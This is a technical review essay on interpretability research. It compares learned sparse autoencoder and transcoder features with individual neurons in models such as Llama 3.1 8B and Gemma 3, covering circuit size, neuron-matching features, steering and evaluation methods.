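This evidence is limited because the researchers chose which features to present and pushed them far outside their normal range. Paulo and colleagues warn that a strong enough intervention can be trivial to interpret, because it can force the same output every time. They therefore compared interventions of equal strength in Gemma 2 9B, and the effects of SAE features were still more interpretable than those of random ones.

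Korznikov and colleagues also tested causal editing, which aims to change one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start did as well as the fully trained one. However, a trained mask chooses which features to change, so an edit can succeed by combining features that mean little individually. This result is therefore weaker evidence against steering a single feature whose effect someone has predicted.

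None of these experiments compares features with neurons. A neuron also adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, so fixing its activation could also change the output predictably, but Templeton and colleagues report no such trials. The closest comparison is the 2023 test of output effects, in which Claude's median accuracy was 74% for the real features, 53% for the neurons and 50% for the shuffled model's features. This is good evidence that features had more interpretable effects than neurons in a one-layer model, where the units act almost directly on the output, but in Sonnet half of the model's layers lie between a feature and the output.

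## Do later comparisons in other models still separate features from neurons?

Two 2026 papers compared learned features with neurons in open models, and neurons did better in both than earlier work had suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted how many neurons a model needs for a simple task. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for copies of neurons among transcoder features.

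### How many neurons does a task need?

Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of units that can do the task without the rest. They ranked units by their influence on the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, kept the top-ranked units, and fixed the rest at their average activations. A circuit is faithful if the gap stays as large as in the full model, and complete if fixing the circuit's own units instead makes the gap disappear.

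Earlier studies used the MLP layer's output as their neuron baseline. The layer's final matrix, the down-projection, produces this output by mixing contributions from every neuron in the layer, so its entries don't correspond to single neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations before the down-projection instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers scored each unit's influence with integrated gradients, which averages that influence over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. Switching to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear parts with linear approximations that are exact for the given input, closed the gap between neurons and SAEs trained on MLP outputs. About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were then enough for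 near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it is monosemantic. The test sentences follow four templates, so if a neuron fired on both plural subjects and chess notation, only the plural subjects would appear in the test. Fixing the neuron's activation would disrupt agreement whether or not it had other meanings.

The paper's other main experiment has examples of this. The researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found 257 influential neurons, and sorted 23 of them into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and the automatic description of one in the Austin group is about words ending in "un". Even so, steering worked for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from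 the capital to the state.

### Was the earlier neuron baseline fair?

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing compared learned features with neurons, and the features clearly did better. The researchers set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero, tried a range of thresholds, and compared the remaining activations with transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that this only tests neurons selected by how active they are. Anthropic didn't report the more direct comparison, which would keep the same tracing method and replace the learned features with neurons. This is a good objection to the circuit results, but it doesn't explain why the neurons also scored lower on interpretability.

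Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders in Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the most active neurons at each token, these reproduced both the layer's output and the model's predictions worse than transcoders did. They then added a small correction by training a linear map to adjust the output of the neurons they had kept. With this map, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, although the layer's output still matched less well. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But they trained the map partly on the prediction measure itself and mention no such step for the transcoders, so the comparison may favour the neurons.

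### Transcoder features that match one neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder feature reads from an MLP layer's input and writes to its output, as a neuron does, so the researchers could compare feature and neuron weights directly.

The neurons in these models are gated, which means that each activation is a product of two readings of the layer's input $\mathbf{x}$:

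$$a_i = \sigma(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The activation is strongly positive when the input points along $\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{g}_i$ and strongly negative when it points along $\mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{u}_i$. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights each have a cosine similarity above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding weights of a single neuron. These cutoffs are far above chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 such units per layer, and a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the closest of their input directions.

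| Gemma 3 model | Share of dictionary (cutoff 0.6) | Share of activations (cutoff 0.6) | Share of dictionary (cutoff 0.7) | Share of activations (cutoff 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

The figures for 0.6 come from one layer two-thirds of the way through each model, and those for 0.7 are averages over the later half of the layers. In both cases, neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but account for roughly half or more of the activations, because they fire much more often than other features.

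The researchers attribute the rising share of neuron features in the dictionary to larger models having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. That can explain only part of the rise, because the 27B model has 3.1 times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model, but its share of neuron features at the 0.6 cutoff is 6.3 times as high. The 27B model has about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 signed neurons, which means that many neurons must have several near-copies among the features.

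The figures for the 0.7 cutoff are probably more reliable. The researchers tested how well a neuron's activation predicts when its matching feature fires, using the AUC, which is the chance that the neuron is more active on a token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Among pairs with closely matching output weights, the median AUC was about 0.98 at input similarities of 0.70 to 0.85, but only about 0.66 at 0.50 to 0.70. The lower range had just 15 pairs, but the result suggests that a feature just above the 0.6 cutoff may not follow its neuron closely.

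### Do the other features reflect anything in the layer?

If a feature reflects something real in the model, a second training run should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point. In a transcoder with about a million features, 22,000 recurred in the second run, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Overall, 91% of the neuron features recurred, compared with about 1% of the others.

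However, these transcoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active at each token. The researchers also trained transcoders with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. With 262,000 features, a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the recurring features don't match any single neuron, which the researchers don't explain. Their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer seems too strong, at least for JumpReLU.

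They also tested whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input in the same way as the real layer. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer at a given token is a matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between two of these matrices:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} J^{\text{MLP}}_{ab}\, J^{\text{TC}}_{ab}}{\|J^{\text{MLP}}\|\,\|J^{\text{TC}}\|}$$

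The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so the researchers could calculate the alignment for any subset of features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features.

Neuron features align closely with the real layer's Jacobian partly because of how they are defined. The Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, and a feature with nearly the same weights as a neuron contributes nearly the same term. The 0.05 is more informative, because features that combined several neurons in the way the layer does should also align with the Jacobian. But this test covers only very small changes to the input, and the researchers didn't check whether larger interventions give the same result.

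A case study on addition in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. In one transcoder, 87 features write to the same output directions as 28 neurons that the model uses to add, and 63 of these features closely match a neuron's output weights. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, and removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of training. But the 24 do seem to matter once the 63 are gone, since accuracy fell much further when both groups were removed.

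### Where learned features still do better

The sort evaluation, which Anthropic introduced in August 2024, tests whether the texts that activate a unit belong together. A language model receives texts that activate one unit, texts that activate another, and one extra text that activates one of the two, and must identify which. Random guessing would be right half the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski used ten example texts per unit. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from across the whole range.

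The tie at the top is weaker evidence for monosemantic neurons than it looks, because a neuron with several unrelated meanings could also score highly. Suppose a neuron has three such meanings, all equally common. The chance that at least one of the ten examples shares the extra text's meaning is $1 - (2/3)^{10}$, or about 98%. A judge that recognised every such match and otherwise guessed would be right about 99% of the time. Even with 11 meanings, it would be right about 81% of the time.

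Neurons also detected broad categories well. On 113 classification tasks covering subjects such as sentiment and programming code, the best single neuron slightly outperformed the best single transcoder feature on average in all eight models tested. The tasks where the neuron did not outperform the feature mostly involved bigrams, pairs of adjacent words such as "social security".

The researchers tested 1,500 bigrams. For each one, they picked the unit in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the bigram appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of bigrams when the units were transcoder features and 0.0% when they were neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, and a transcoder trained with a simpler method reached only 2.6%, so a transcoder's advantage depends heavily on how it was trained.

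In Gemma, a classifier that used eight neurons from one layer could distinguish a bigram from near misses with an average AUC of at least 0.98, so several neurons together carry this information. Superposition would predict this for concepts that are individually rare.

The features that respond to "red" show how a transcoder can combine two to four neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". None is specific to red, but a TopK transcoder has features that are. Four neurons together can approximate the output direction of one such feature with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. Google's transcoder for the same layer has no such feature in the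 circuit, and one of its neuron features mixes "red" and "transparent" as the first neuron does.

It is also possible to build features from small groups of neurons without training an SAE or transcoder. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, collect an MLP layer's activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

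$$A \approx ZY, \quad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, given as a list of neuron weights with all but the largest set to zero. $Y$ gives the strength of each feature at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, these features detected their concepts about as well as published SAE features and steered the model's text towards those concepts more effectively.

In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week share a core group of neurons. Amplifying the core made all seven day names more likely. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day made that day more likely and most of the others less likely. Someone searching for a single "Monday" neuron could easily miss this arrangement.

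Shafran and colleagues extracted at most 400 features at a time, whereas SAEs can have millions. For the steering test, they compared 100 of their own features with 100 random features from much larger SAEs. The SAE features may have represented narrower concepts, which are probably harder to steer towards. SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, also did worse at steering, so narrower concepts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

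### Counting features or counting activations

The 82% figure for Sonnet weights every feature equally, however often it fires. In the million-feature transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for Gemma, neuron features made up about 1% of the dictionary but accounted for 12.8% of activations. The average neuron feature therefore fired about 13 times as often as the average other feature.

If the remaining 18% of Sonnet's features also fired 13 times as often as the others, they would account for about 74% of all feature activations. There is no evidence that they do, but the published result doesn't rule it out. The share of activations matters more than the share of the dictionary for explaining what the model does on ordinary text, but less for finding rare concepts.

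It is also unclear how many neuron features the Sonnet test would have detected. If a neuron feature's correlation with its neuron is typically about 0.58, as the simple on/off model suggests, a cutoff of 0.3 would probably detect many of them.

But that estimate counts a neuron as firing only when it is among the 32 most active at a token, and Templeton and colleagues mention no such threshold. Including a neuron's weaker activations would lower the correlation. If a neuron's activations followed a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and the feature fired only on the 0.1% of tokens where the neuron was most active, the correlation would be about 0.16. The activations of Gemma's neurons do peak sharply at zero and have heavy tails, so some neuron features could fall below the cutoff.

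The results from transcoders may not carry over to Sonnet's SAEs. A transcoder learns to imitate one MLP layer, whose output is a sum of contributions from that layer's neurons, so copying the most active neurons is an obvious way to reduce its error. Sonnet's SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which also contains the token embedding, the attention outputs and the contributions of many MLP layers. Templeton and colleagues also searched for matching neurons only in the first half of the model, where neuron features are less common in most of the open models.

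Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of a single MLP layer but didn't study residual-stream SAEs. In the two they trained, 4.4% of features matched a neuron at a looser cutoff of 0.5, and those features accounted for 19.2% of activations. So SAEs can copy neurons too, at least when they reconstruct only one layer's output.

Their preliminary results on cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, may be more relevant to Sonnet. In both models tested, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its input weights resembled those of any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. If Sonnet's SAE features also combine contributions from several layers, as Templeton and colleagues suspected, fewer of them should match a single neuron than features in a single-layer transcoder do.
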